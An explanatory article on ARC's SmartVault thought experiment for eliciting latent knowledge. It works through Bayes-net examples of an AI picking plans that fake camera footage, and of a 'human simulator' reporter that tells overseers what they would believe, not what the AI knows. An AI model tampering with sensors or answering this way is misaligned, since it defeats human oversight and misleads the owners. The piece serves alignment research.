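# The SmartVault thought experiment and its Bayes-net models of what an AI and a human know

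## The vault, the camera and the AI that predicts the footage

The SmartVault is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. An AI operates a building full of sensors and actuators to keep a diamond from being stolen, while the diamond's human owners watch the room through a camera. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the building to illustrate the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train an AI to report what it knows about facts that its human overseers cannot see. Published in December 2021, it was the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano had founded earlier that year.

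### How the machine chooses its actions

The humans can see the room, but they don't know how to work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief. So they build an AI with three parts to do it for them.

The central part is the predictor, a model that learns from past footage. It takes the camera's footage so far and one sequence of actions the building could take, and predicts what the camera will show if the building carries them out. A person could follow some of these sequences, such as closing a door, but many are far too complicated for anyone to trace from start to finish.

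People can still watch the predicted footage, and their judgment of whether they like it is the score. They can't watch a clip for every possible sequence, so the developers train another model to predict their judgments.

The last part is a search over action sequences. Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing it as brute force: the machine runs each sequence through the predictor, scores the resulting footage, and carries out the sequence whose footage scores best. They also assume the building chooses all its actions at once, whereas a real one would act, observe the result and plan again. They don't expect the basic picture to change in a practical system, which would search more cleverly and contain more learned models, each of which could raise the same problem.

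In symbols, let $u$ be the footage so far, $a$ a sequence of actions, $v$ the footage to come and $s(v)$ the human score. The machine carries out the $a$ that makes

$$\sum_v P(v \mid u, a)\, s(v)$$

as large as possible, where the predictor supplies the probabilities $P$. No term in this expression refers to the diamond.

### Why the search can select tampering

Suppose the predicted footage shows a diamond sitting on its pedestal all night. At least four situations could produce that footage. The defences may have worked, so that the diamond is safe. Someone may have swapped it for a convincing fake. The camera may be showing old footage while the pedestal stands empty. Or, as in the example from *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK*, a screen in front of the camera may be displaying a diamond.

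In this example with invented figures, the search compares three plans for a night when a thief is coming. The score is 1 if a diamond is visible throughout and 0 otherwise.

| Plan | Chance that the footage shows a diamond | Chance that the real diamond is still there |
|---|---|---|
| Bar the doors | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Let the thief in, and put a glass copy on the pedestal | 0.95 | 0 |
| Let the thief in, and feed the camera yesterday's recording | 0.99 | 0 |

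The expected score of each plan is the number in its middle column, so the machine plays the recording. The right-hand column never enters the calculation, so this choice requires no malice or wish to be rid of the diamond. Stopping a good thief can also be harder than faking footage of an uneventful night.

A weak predictor would partly protect the owners. If it couldn't predict that a glass copy would look right on camera, or that the recording would play without a visible seam, the search wouldn't favor those plans. The problem gets worse as the predictor improves and the search covers more plans, but those same improvements make the building better at stopping thieves.

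### More cameras, or no such machine

The obvious remedy is to add more sensors. The owners could install cameras that watch each other, or hire more attentive viewers. They could also send a person into the vault to look around and report back, though Christiano and colleagues count her as another sensor. Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to set up many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them, for two reasons.

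One problem is that the approach may fail once the AI is sophisticated enough and its plans complex enough. In the expression above, a new camera makes $v$ longer, but the score still depends only on $v$. The camera rules out plans that would have fooled the old cameras but not the new one. Plans that fool every camera may remain, depending on the building and the AI. ARC wants training methods that work even in the worst case, so a defence that happens to work is not enough. The same problem applies to the inspector, and in the case that worries ARC most, the AI incapacitates her and writes the report itself.

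Christiano and colleagues' other reason is that the owners, who installed the SmartVault to stop thieves, now keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the SmartVault itself. The researchers call this situation unnecessarily dangerous and unstable, and would like to avoid a world in which powerful AI systems search for plans that fool people.

Neither reason shows that extra sensors would fail. The worst-case argument will persuade someone who wants a guarantee, but a developer satisfied with good odds could reasonably keep adding cameras for quite a while. The instability objection seems harder to dismiss, because it applies even while the cameras are working. ARC's later description of its research, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, gives the vault many cameras from the start, and the question is still whether the diamond will stay or only appear to stay.

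One could also refuse to build machines that pick incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences. Christiano and colleagues grant that this would avoid the risk, but they worry that such machines may be very effective. There would then be strong incentives to build them, and somebody might deploy one despite the danger. This is a claim about competition between developers, and the vault story is not evidence for or against it. A reader who rejects the claim can still be interested in the technical problem.

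### Asking the predictor

ARC prefers to ask the AI what is happening. A model that correctly predicts the footage from a doctored camera has presumably inferred that the camera will be doctored. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as working in two stages, first inferring what is happening and then turning the result into video. They propose a second output, the reporter, which shares the first stage with the predictor but answers questions in words instead of producing footage.

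The question for the reporter is "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If its answers are honest, they are "yes" for the night on which the defences work and "no" for the nights with the fake and the old recording. The humans then judge the footage and the answer together, and the two tampering plans lose their high scores. Nobody has to understand how the trick was going to work, since a "no" is enough to reject the plan. Nor does anyone have to settle what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. The question concerns a concrete fact about a room, of a sort that people already understand, and in the cases ARC cares about it has an unambiguous answer. (ARC calls such questions narrow.)

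Humans can label the reporter's training data only when they can tell what happened. In the first training strategy that Christiano and colleagues consider, a weak AI operates the actuators, so any tampering is crude enough for a viewer to spot. Humans label these episodes, and the developers train the reporter on the labels, hoping that it will still answer honestly when a much stronger AI controls the actuators.

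The catch is that two quite different reporters could give the same answers on all the easy episodes: a direct translator, which answers from what the predictor has worked out, and a human simulator, which answers whatever a human would conclude from the footage and the actions. (Both names have lasted; *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models, explains the problem with them.)

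### Bayes nets and the words that go with them

ARC's method is a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a test case, a hypothetical but possible world in which the strategy produces a reporter that gives bad answers. If the test case is sound, the builder must propose another strategy. Soon after the report came out, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* stated that ARC had found a failure case for every strategy it had thought of so far.

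A test case needs only the details that affect whether the strategy works. For the vault, these are how the predictor reasons internally and how the humans who label the footage reason. ARC models both with Bayes nets.

A Bayes net, or Bayesian network, is a graph of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, called its "parent". Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. The example in Darwiche (2010), *Bayesian networks*, resembles the vault because it includes a sensor that someone may have tampered with. Fire and tampering are both parents of an alarm. The alarm goes off with probability 0.99 if there is a fire and no tampering, 0.85 if there is tampering and no fire, 0.5 if there are both, and 0.0001 if there is neither. Together, the arrows and tables determine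 one probability for every combination of values in the net.

A net for the vault can be even smaller, with three variables: whether a robber gets in, whether the diamond is there, and whether the camera shows a diamond. Arrows run from the robber to both the diamond and the camera, because he can interfere with either, and from the diamond to the camera. Suppose a robber gets in one night in ten. He takes the diamond on half of those nights, and on one in five of the nights he takes it, he also fakes the picture. If the diamond is there, the camera always shows it.

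Inference means computing the probabilities of unobserved variables from the values of observed ones. Before anyone looks at the footage, the chance that the diamond is gone is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The camera shows a diamond on 95 nights in 100 because the diamond is there, and on 1 night in 100 because a robber took it and faked the picture. So if the footage shows a diamond, the chance of theft falls to 1 in 96, or about 1 percent, and the chance that a robber got in at all falls from 10 percent to about 6.

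That calculation ran backwards along the arrows, from the camera to the diamond, but inference can also run forwards. Pearl and Russell (2010) explain in *Bayesian Networks* that a net lets one compute the probabilities of any subset of its variables given evidence about any other subset. In ARC's test case, the predictor starts from the early footage and the actions and infers everything else, including the later footage. The humans start from the actions and all of the footage and infer what must have happened in the room. For a toy net, one can list every possible world and add up the probabilities, as above, but a large net would need an approximate method.

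An ontology is the set of variables that a person or a machine uses to represent the world. In the little net above, the ontology consists of a robber, a diamond and a camera image. A different net might have a variable for what occupies each point in the room and none for "the diamond". Alignment researchers were using the word before ARC did. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) used it for an agent's model of its environment, and asked what happens to the agent's goal when the agent replaces the model in which that goal was defined. Christiano and colleagues know of no earlier write-up of the task of matching one ontology to another, which they regard as the hard part of their own problem. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

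A variable is latent for a party that doesn't observe it, so the word "latent" is incomplete unless we say who that party is. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that ARC never does. They take "latent" to mean latent for whoever is asking the questions, here the humans, and note that this reading fits every difficulty ARC raises. The AI may or may not be able to observe the variable.

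Their examples show two ways one party can know more than another about a latent variable. Astronomers had inferred the planet Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it was latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. Galle then had an observation that the others lacked. In another example, a drone sends its operator all the data from its camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The operator can't interpret the lidar points, but the AI on the drone can, so it has much better guesses about the shapes of nearby objects, although neither of them observes those shapes directly.

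The SmartVault in ARC's test case resembles the drone. The humans who label the episodes see everything the predictor sees, which is the early footage and the list of actions. They also see the later footage, which the predictor has to forecast. If the predictor can still judge better than they can whether the diamond is there, it must be because of its model of the building and what it can infer with that model.

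## What it means to say the predictor knows about the tampering

The claim that the predictor can judge better than its owners whether the diamond is there depends on inferring what it knows from what it forecasts. Christiano and colleagues make that inference in a few sentences and put "know" in quotation marks. They need some notion of knowledge because they are not concerned with a reporter that answers wrongly out of ignorance. To defeat a training strategy, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong.

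### From a correct forecast to knowledge

Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond if the building carries out a certain plan.
2. Under that plan, the camera will show a diamond only because of tampering.
3. A predictor that gets such a forecast right must have worked out, somewhere in its computation, that the tampering will happen.

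The conclusion is that the predictor represents the tampering. The first two premises are true by assumption in the vault story, so the argument depends on the third, which is false as stated.

Suppose, with invented figures, that on 989 nights out of 1,000 the diamond is safe and the camera shows it. On 10 nights a thief takes the diamond and leaves yesterday's recording playing, so the camera still shows a diamond. On the remaining night a thief takes the diamond but the recording fails, and the camera shows an empty pedestal. A predictor that ignores its inputs and always forecasts a diamond has no knowledge of thieves or recordings, yet it is right 99.9 percent of the time, including on all 10 nights when the recording plays.

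A second predictor, which tracks what the thief does and whether the recording runs, is right on all 1,000 nights. It disagrees with the first only on the night when the recording fails, when it correctly forecasts an empty pedestal. So accuracy on the nights with tampering is not enough for the argument. The forecast must also depend on the tampering, meaning that if the thief had come and the tampering had not happened, the predictor would have forecast something else.

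Part of this dependence follows from how the SmartVault chooses plans. If it reliably picks tampering plans over honest ones, its predictor's forecasts must vary with the plan. If the predictor forecast a diamond whatever the building did, every plan would get the same score, and the search would have no basis for favoring a recording over barred doors. In the earlier example, the recording won because the predictor rated it more likely than barred doors to show a diamond.

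A forecast that depends on a plan's commands may not depend on the tampering itself. Suppose every past plan that played a recording also sent a command to one particular circuit. The predictor might have learned only that a diamond appears on screen after that command, without representing anything about the camera. Its forecast would change if the command were removed, but we could hardly say it had worked out what happens to the camera. Unplugging the recorder and still sending the command would reveal this shortcut, because the predictor would still forecast a diamond. The argument that the predictor knows about the tampering is therefore strongest for plans unlike any in the training footage, where a remembered pairing wouldn't give the right forecast. Christiano and colleagues seem to have such plans in mind, since their example is a correct forecast of how a complicated sequence of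 actions will end.

Inferring what the predictor represents from what it forecasts is easier in the Bayes-net test case. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that if the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somehow in the probabilities it infers for its variables. There may be no single variable for tampering, though. Some variables could be as low-level as the voltage on a wire, and the tampering might be a pattern across thousands of them.

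### Seven informal criteria

The appendix that states the problem lists seven features that together strongly suggest an AI knew a better answer than the one it gave. For example, the reporter might answer that the camera shows the room as it is when the camera is playing a recording. The table lists each feature with an example of what it rules out; the examples are not ARC's. "Loss" is the measure of error that training reduces.

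| Criterion | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|
| The question is unambiguously about something in the world, on this night and in the relevant training examples | A question about whether the AI is "trying" to deceive anyone |
| The two answers are very different | Two estimates of the thief's height that differ by less than the uncertainty about it |
| The thing in question has observable effects, which humans roughly understand | A hidden property that people cannot connect with anything they might see |
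| The AI understands how humans use the relevant words, and would answer correctly where humans can find out the truth | An AI that takes "tampering" to mean any movement of the camera |
| The thing in question matters to the loss, so that the best forecast depends on it | What the thief had for breakfast |
| A feature of the AI's computation is robustly correlated with the thing in question, and this correlation causes the lower loss | The predictor that always forecasts a diamond |
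| On this night in particular, the output gets a much lower loss than it would if the wrong answer were the better one, because of that same feature | An AI that usually tracks tampering but got tonight's forecast right by luck |

The criterion about an internal feature requires that the feature correlate robustly with tampering and that this correlation causally improve the predictor's forecasts. A feature that registers rain could correlate with tampering because thieves prefer rainy nights, but that correlation is not robust, since it fails when a thief comes in dry weather. Another feature might track tampering perfectly but fail the causal requirement because the rest of the network never uses it.

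The last criterion comes closest to the dependence that the base-rate case requires, but it is loosely worded. It compares the real world with "some kind of counterfactual" in which the wrong answer would have been better. For the question about tampering, the counterfactual could be a night when the recording fails. The constant predictor would get the footage wrong that night, so its forecast scores better in the real world than in the counterfactual. The predictor fails the criterion only because no feature that tracks the recording is responsible for the difference.

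For the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the counterfactual might be a night when the doors hold. The camera shows a diamond on that night too, so the forecast scores equally well in both worlds. Even a predictor that understood everything would therefore fail the criterion. The criterion works better for questions about tampering than for questions about the diamond, unless one chooses the counterfactual carefully.

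ARC doesn't present the list as a definition. It doesn't think the criteria are necessary for knowledge, and it doesn't know how to test for them in an arbitrary system. It also accepts that a case might meet all seven even though, intuitively, the AI didn't really know. The builder would then have to argue that point, and human judgment would decide. ARC calls this unsatisfactory but doesn't expect a formal definition until someone solves the problem.

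ARC thinks it can work without a definition of knowledge because the failures it has found so far are clear-cut. A human simulator gives wrong answers no matter how simple the question is or how well the predictor understands the world. ARC would count it as significant progress if someone devised a strategy whose failures left room for debate about what the AI "really knew".

This is a sensible position for people who are looking for clear failures on paper. It is less help to someone who has a trained network and suspects that its answers leave something out, because she needs a test. (Researchers working with causal diagrams have since defined an honest answer formally.)

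### Narrow questions and the history behind the footage

The criteria require a question with a definite answer, so ARC keeps to narrow questions about concrete facts that people already understand. The AI doesn't have to explain new concepts or decide borderline cases. Christiano and colleagues use harder examples than the missing diamond to show where the limits are.

In one example, an AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no concept of a chair as a lasting object. A woman asks it whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, because in her model, its being the same chair explains why it looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. But if someone had swapped the chair for a lookalike at 7:05, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, even if the swap relied on principles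 she couldn't understand. If the person had instead replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, people might argue about whether it was still the same chair, but that explanation would be just as wrong.

The same reasoning applies to a diamond whose atoms somebody replaces one by one over the years. Philosophers could argue about whether the owners still have their original diamond, but even without settling that, they could reject the claim that it looks the same because nobody has touched it.

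In another example, people ask an AI to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. ARC would ask why the object has the properties of a strawberry. It doesn't require the AI to say whether the object really is a strawberry, since nobody has said exactly which arrangements of atoms count. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier strawberry, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The object on the plate has no such history. ARC would accept the answer that something beyond human understanding had happened, or even that the atoms had come together by chance, but the AI would be wrong to say that someone picked the strawberry from a plant.

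In the fuzziest example, the AI knows that viruses cause the flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. If ten people fall ill after a party, and the overseers can explain such a cluster only by miasma, the AI should tell them that miasma was present, because "miasma" is their word for the real thing that produces such clusters. But if someone poisoned everyone on the guest list, the AI should not attribute the illness to miasma, even though the overseers might. Christiano and colleagues would not accept a failure on this question as a compelling counterexample, because the overseers' idea of miasma is too vague to support unambiguous statements.

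In each of these cases the AI has to distinguish the normal causal history of an observation from other histories that would produce the same observation. ARC lists several alternatives for footage of people who look safe and happy. The data might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointed at a moving picture. The people might be automata or trained actors, or tiny computers might control some of their neurons. Once the normal causes are broken, the footage could show almost anything, and it looks ordinary only because somebody deliberately made it look that way. For the vault, the normal history is that the diamond stayed where it was and a working camera filmed it. The reporter must not claim that this happened when a different history produced the footage. Researchers have since tried to detect abnormal causes of this kind inside real networks.

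Narrow questions can expose interference only where the human has a causal explanation that the interference makes false. ARC illustrates this limit with a man called Bob. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. Alice never had an explanation beyond randomness, so ARC would let the AI answer "randomness" if she asked why he said it. But if she asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris", she assumes that he remembers it. If a machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain and supplies the word, the AI would be wrong to say that he learned it in school. Narrow questions can therefore easily expose a doctored camera, since everyone has a causal explanation of how cameras work, but not interference that looks to people like ordinary noise. ARC hopes to deal with subtle manipulation by other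 means.

### What philosophers ask of a belief

A network trained only to forecast footage could still know things. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) defend a similar claim about language models, which are trained to predict text. They think that denying it confuses what training rewards with how the system earns the reward. Evolution rewards reproduction, yet people came to track the truth about some things. The same could hold for a network that forecasts video. This argument shows only that such a network could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein claim no more for it.

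In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) offers a way to avoid the dispute about minds. A belief is an attitude to a proposition, such as "it is hot outside", and people usually think beliefs require a mind. Chalmers proposes a broader class of "generalized propositional attitudes" that do not. For example, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal without our having to credit it with a mental life. The SmartVault's predictor can represent the fact that a recording will play in this same sense, which is all the vault argument requires.

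According to Chalmers, many theories of what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another appeal to information, use or both. On the information view, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which might be those of training. On the use view, what a state represents depends on what it does further on in the system. ARC's criterion about an internal feature combines the two, since it requires a correlation that improves the forecasts.

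Chalmers gives an example from a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. A probe, a separate classifier that reads the network's internal activity, could tell whether a particular square held a black piece. Altering the activity to match a white piece led the network to choose moves that suited one. A similar experiment on the vault would change the predictor's state from "the recording will play" to "the recording will fail" and check whether the predictor then forecasts an empty pedestal. This would test whether the forecast depends on that state, a dependence that the base-rate case showed to be missing from the argument.

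Finding that the concept of a recording was active in the predictor would not be enough to show that it knows about the tampering. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active in a system that represents "don't kill humans". A supposition also differs from a belief. The SmartVault's predictor evaluates many plans that the building will never carry out, so it represents conditionals such as "if the building does this, the recording will play". The owners need only such a conditional to reject the plan.

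Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more. They set four standards for a belief-like state in a language model, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** what one reads off the state is mostly true on matters where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the readings are consistent with one another, extend to logical combinations of sentences, and survive a change of wording.
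- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a probe reads a language model's beliefs. Other researchers had trained probes to do this, and the probes were over 80 percent accurate on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had detected a property that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Many properties do, including "true and believed by most Westerners". The vault's owners have the same problem with their labels, which fit the human simulator as well as the direct translator.

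The predictor in ARC's toy setting would do well by most of these standards. With exact inference, the probabilities in a Bayes net are automatically coherent, and the net uses them to produce its forecast. The thought experiment assumes that the predictor is accurate. Use is hard to test in a language model, because nobody knows the overall procedure by which the model turns beliefs into text. It is easier to test in a video predictor, which only forecasts footage.

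Uniformity is the condition most likely to fail. One group of variables might track screens in front of the lens and another might track old recordings, with no shared representation of tampering. Marks and Tegmark found that the internal direction separating true from false in language models can differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity. They also treat uniformity as a practical requirement, which makes a representation useful to people who want to read it. A predictor without it could still have worked out that there is a screen in front of the lens. The reporter would be harder to build, but the vault argument would still hold as long as the forecast depends on the screen.

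In the hard cases, it can be unclear what the predictor's state represents at all. Many philosophers hold that what a state represents depends partly on the system's surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's example, people on a distant planet use "water" for a different substance that looks the same as ours, so their word and their thoughts refer to that substance. By the same reasoning, a predictor trained on a vault that had always held a glass copy might have a state that represents glass, even if it were internally identical to a predictor trained on diamonds. Chalmers suggests that interpreters can usually get by with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". The equivalent for the vault would be "the sparkling stone on the pedestal", but this also fits a glass copy, so the owners would do better to ask about history, such as whether anyone has replaced the stone since yesterday.

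## Two Bayes nets and two ways of answering, worked through with numbers

In ARC's test case, the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, so we can write down exactly what a reporter must compute to answer honestly. We can also write down what else it could compute that would do just as well in training.

### What each net computes

To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the nodes for the early footage $u$ and the actions $a$ at their actual values. It then computes the joint distribution of all the other nodes, meaning a probability for every combination of their values, and reads off the later footage $v$. If $z$ stands for all the remaining nodes in the predictor's net, the forecast is

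$$P_{\text{AI}}(v \mid u, a) = \sum_z P_{\text{AI}}(z, v \mid u, a).$$

The search over plans uses only the left-hand side. The information that the owners want is in $z$, which the sum averages away.

The humans who label the training episodes also fix $v$. They infer a distribution over their own remaining nodes, $P_{\text{H}}(h \mid u, a, v)$, and answer each question from the relevant ones. In Christiano and colleagues' drawing, the answer depends on two nodes, $h_3$ and $h_4$. One node might be enough for the question about the diamond.

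On this description, the humans have the later footage and the predictor does not, but that difference is not why two reporters would disagree. An appendix describes a more realistic predictor, a variational autoencoder, which is a neural network that learns to compress its data and to rebuild the data from the compressed description. One part of the network estimates the hidden state $z$ from the early footage and the actions, a second estimates it from those plus the later footage, and a third turns $z$ back into video. Training penalizes bad reconstructions and any gap between the two estimates. The developers train the reporter on the second estimate, so both kinds of reporter can use the same video, and the calculations below condition on it for both.

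### The two reporters as functions

Let $\text{Answer}(q, p)$ be the procedure by which humans turn a distribution $p$ over their own nodes into an answer to a question $q$. The direct translator is then

$$\text{Direct}(q) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\ c\,[P_{\text{AI}}(z \mid u, a, v)]\big)$$

and the human simulator is

$$\text{Simulated}(q) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\ P_{\text{H}}(h \mid u, a, v)\big).$$

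The function $c$ maps each setting of the predictor's nodes to the matching setting of the human's nodes. The square brackets mean applying $c$ to every setting and adding the probabilities of those that map to the same human setting. The formulas follow an earlier post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, where they are called IntendedAnswer and HumanAnswer. The human in that post is idealized and makes no mistakes in Bayesian inference.

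Christiano and colleagues give an example of $c$. Suppose the human has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has no such node, but it has one for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. To set the human's node, the direct translator searches these points for the diamond and picks the human's option that covers its location. If the video appears to show a robber being stopped at the door, but the predictor has placed the diamond in his pack, the direct translator reports that the diamond is in the pack.

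Nobody has a general recipe for $c$, and Christiano and colleagues concede that they can't say precisely what it should do or even why it should exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because both somehow correspond to the same reality, so one could translate from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human's net. They think they can put off the general question because a counterexample needs only one case where the right translation is obvious.

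The human simulator doesn't use $c$. It only needs to translate the early footage, the actions and the later footage, and everything else comes from inference in the human's net. Since $z$ does not appear in its formula, the predictor's information about the room affects the human simulator's answers only through the video.

### A vault with three variables

The example that follows is an invented illustration, not one of ARC's. Apart from the action, its net has three yes-or-no variables:

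- $R$: the camera replays old footage.
- $D$: the diamond is present.
- $V$: the later video shows a diamond.

The action has an arrow to $R$, since some plans start a replay and others don't. $R$ has an arrow to $D$, because a thief does much better when the camera is blind, and both have arrows to $V$. The early footage is unremarkable, so it can drop out of the notation. The predictor and the human agree on the following probabilities:

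| Probability | Value |
|---|---|
| Diamond present, given a replay: $P(D \mid R)$ | 0.05 |
| Diamond present, given no replay: $P(D \mid \text{not } R)$ | 0.95 |
| Video shows a diamond, given a replay: $P(V \mid R)$ | 1 |
| Video shows a diamond, given no replay and the diamond present: $P(V \mid \text{not } R, D)$ | 0.99 |
| Video shows a diamond, given no replay and the diamond gone: $P(V \mid \text{not } R, \text{not } D)$ | 0.01 |

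The remaining table gives the probability of a replay for each action. For one complicated action sequence, called $x$, the entry is 0.9 in the predictor's net and 0.001 in the human's. The predictor's entry is high because the commands in $x$ will very likely switch the camera feed to a recording. The human sees a long list of commands, none of which looks suspicious, and assumes the usual rate for such faults, one night in a thousand. ARC included this situation, in which the predictor's net correctly predicts tampering and nothing looks wrong in the human's, among the difficulties that entries to its prize contest had to handle.

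Because a replay always shows a diamond, only six worlds are possible. Each world's probability is the product of three table entries. For the predictor, the world with a replay, no diamond in the vault and a diamond on screen has probability 0.9 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.855.

| Camera | Diamond | Video shows a diamond | Predictor, action $x$ | Human, action $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Present | Yes | 0.04500 | 0.00005 |
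| Replay | Gone | Yes | 0.85500 | 0.00095 |
| Live | Present | Yes | 0.09405 | 0.93956 |
| Live | Gone | Yes | 0.00005 | 0.00050 |
| Live | Present | No | 0.00095 | 0.00949 |
| Live | Gone | No | 0.00495 | 0.04945 |

Now suppose the video shows a diamond. That eliminates the bottom two rows. The probability that the diamond is present is the total for the remaining rows with a diamond, divided by the total for all four. For the predictor this is

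$$P_{\text{AI}}(D \mid V, x) = \frac{0.04500 + 0.09405}{0.04500 + 0.85500 + 0.09405 + 0.00005} = \frac{0.13905}{0.99410} \approx 0.14,$$

and for the human it is

$$P_{\text{H}}(D \mid V, x) = \frac{0.00005 + 0.93956}{0.00005 + 0.00095 + 0.93956 + 0.00050} = \frac{0.93961}{0.94106} \approx 0.998.$$

The two nets have the same variables, so $c$ only copies the value of $D$ from one net to the other. For the same clip, the direct translator gives a 14 percent probability that the diamond is still there, and the human simulator gives 99.8 percent.

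The human reasons correctly from one wrong number, her estimate that a replay happens on one night in a thousand. The video can't correct it, because a working camera would probably have shown a diamond too. The chance of seeing a diamond is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941 without a replay and 1 with one. Seeing a diamond therefore multiplies her odds of a replay by only 1/0.941, or about 1.06. Her estimate stays close to one in a thousand, and looking more closely at the same picture wouldn't change that.

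If the video shows an empty pedestal, the predictor and the human assign the same probability to the diamond being present. The predictor's is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00495) and the human's is 0.00949 / (0.00949 + 0.04945). Both come to 0.161, which is the chance that the diamond is there and the camera missed it. The probabilities match because the nets differ only on whether there was a replay, and an empty pedestal rules one out. So even under action $x$, the human simulator goes wrong only on footage that looks good. This is a problem because the search over plans looks for that kind of footage.

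Both answers come from one formula. If $r$ is the probability of a replay, the probability of the diamond given a reassuring video is

$$f(r) = \frac{0.05\,r + 0.9405\,(1 - r)}{r + 0.941\,(1 - r)}.$$

The direct translator computes $f(0.9)$ and the human simulator computes $f(0.001)$. The answers can differ even when the human is not so badly wrong. If the predictor's value were 0.5 and the human's were 0.1, the honest answer would be $f(0.5)$, about 0.51 and close to even odds, while the simulated answer would be $f(0.1)$, about 0.90 and a fairly confident yes.

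### One world at a time

In the variational autoencoder version, the reporter receives a single hidden state drawn from the predictor's distribution and answers about the world that state describes. Suppose the predictor draws 100 states for action $x$ and a reassuring video. The diamond is gone in about 86 and present in about 14. The direct translator answers "no" for the 86 and "yes" for the 14. The human simulator gives 99.8 percent every time, because it uses only the video, which is the same for all 100 states.

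*answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* illustrates the same contrast with a cat. In one state of the AI's model there is a cat in the room, and in another someone has hacked the camera to show a video of a cat. The intended map sends the real cat to "real" and the hacked camera to "fake" in the human's model. The other map goes through the observations and sends both to "real".

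The post also points out that the second map can give very different answers for two states even when hardly anything about the room differs between them. For example, a camera hack might be perfect in one state and slightly botched in another, so that a viewer would notice. The intended map sends both states to "fake", while the indirect one sends the perfect hack to "real" and the botched one to something near "fake". If the vault's camera replayed a recording with a visible seam on one night and without it on another, the human simulator would report a replay on the first night and a safe diamond on the second.

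Christiano and colleagues consider a test based on this. They would run the predictor on two nights with nearly identical actions, where the tampering shows on only one of them, and check whether the reporter changes its answer. They think a bad reporter might learn to pass by choosing answers that look consistent to a human across many nights. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes a problem that arises earlier. It is hard to define a neighboring state inside the AI's model without using the human's idea of a neighbor, which brings back the indirect map. Sometimes there may also be no botched version to compare with. ARC asked contestants to allow for undetectable tampering that, as far as a human can tell, does not resemble any tampering a human could detect.

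### What the search does with each answer

For an ordinary plan, such as barring the doors, the chance of a replay is 0.001 in both nets. In the predictor's net, the probability that the diamond is present at the end is 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.95 ≈ 0.949 under the ordinary plan and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14 under $x$.

Suppose a plan scores 1 if the video shows a diamond and the reporter then puts the probability that the diamond is there at 50% or more, and 0 otherwise.

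| Reporter | Expected score, ordinary plan | Expected score, plan $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (footage only) | 0.941 | 0.994 |
| Human simulator | 0.941 | 0.994 |
| Direct translator | 0.941 | 0 |

The building bars the doors when the direct translator is attached, but with the human simulator it carries out $x$, as it would have done with no reporter. Christiano and colleagues say that with a human simulator the owners are back to rewarding the SmartVault for tampering that can fool a person. The owners might even be worse off, because they now have a reporter that assures them the diamond is safe.

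### The same answers on ordinary nights

Only the ordinary plan is simple enough for the training set. Both nets have $P(R) = 0.001$ for this plan, so the last column of the table of worlds also applies to the predictor. If the video shows a diamond, the direct translator computes $f(0.001)$ from the predictor's net, the human simulator computes it from the human's net, and both answer 0.998.

Episodes with obvious tampering don't distinguish the two reporters either. Suppose a weak AI issues the single command "play yesterday's recording". The human can understand that as well as the predictor can, so both nets put the chance of a replay at, say, 0.9, and both reporters give the diamond a 14 percent chance of being in the vault. The human simulator reports tampering whenever a person would have noticed it, so the developers could collect a million such episodes, including thefts and replays,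 and the two reporters would give the same answer in every one.

The standard logarithmic loss puts this in terms of training. It charges a reporter the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeled answer, so that confident mistakes are expensive. Here is what each reporter would pay on a night when the video shows a diamond:

| Episode and label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
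|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan, human label "present" | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Plan $x$, human label "present" | 1.97 | 0.0015 |
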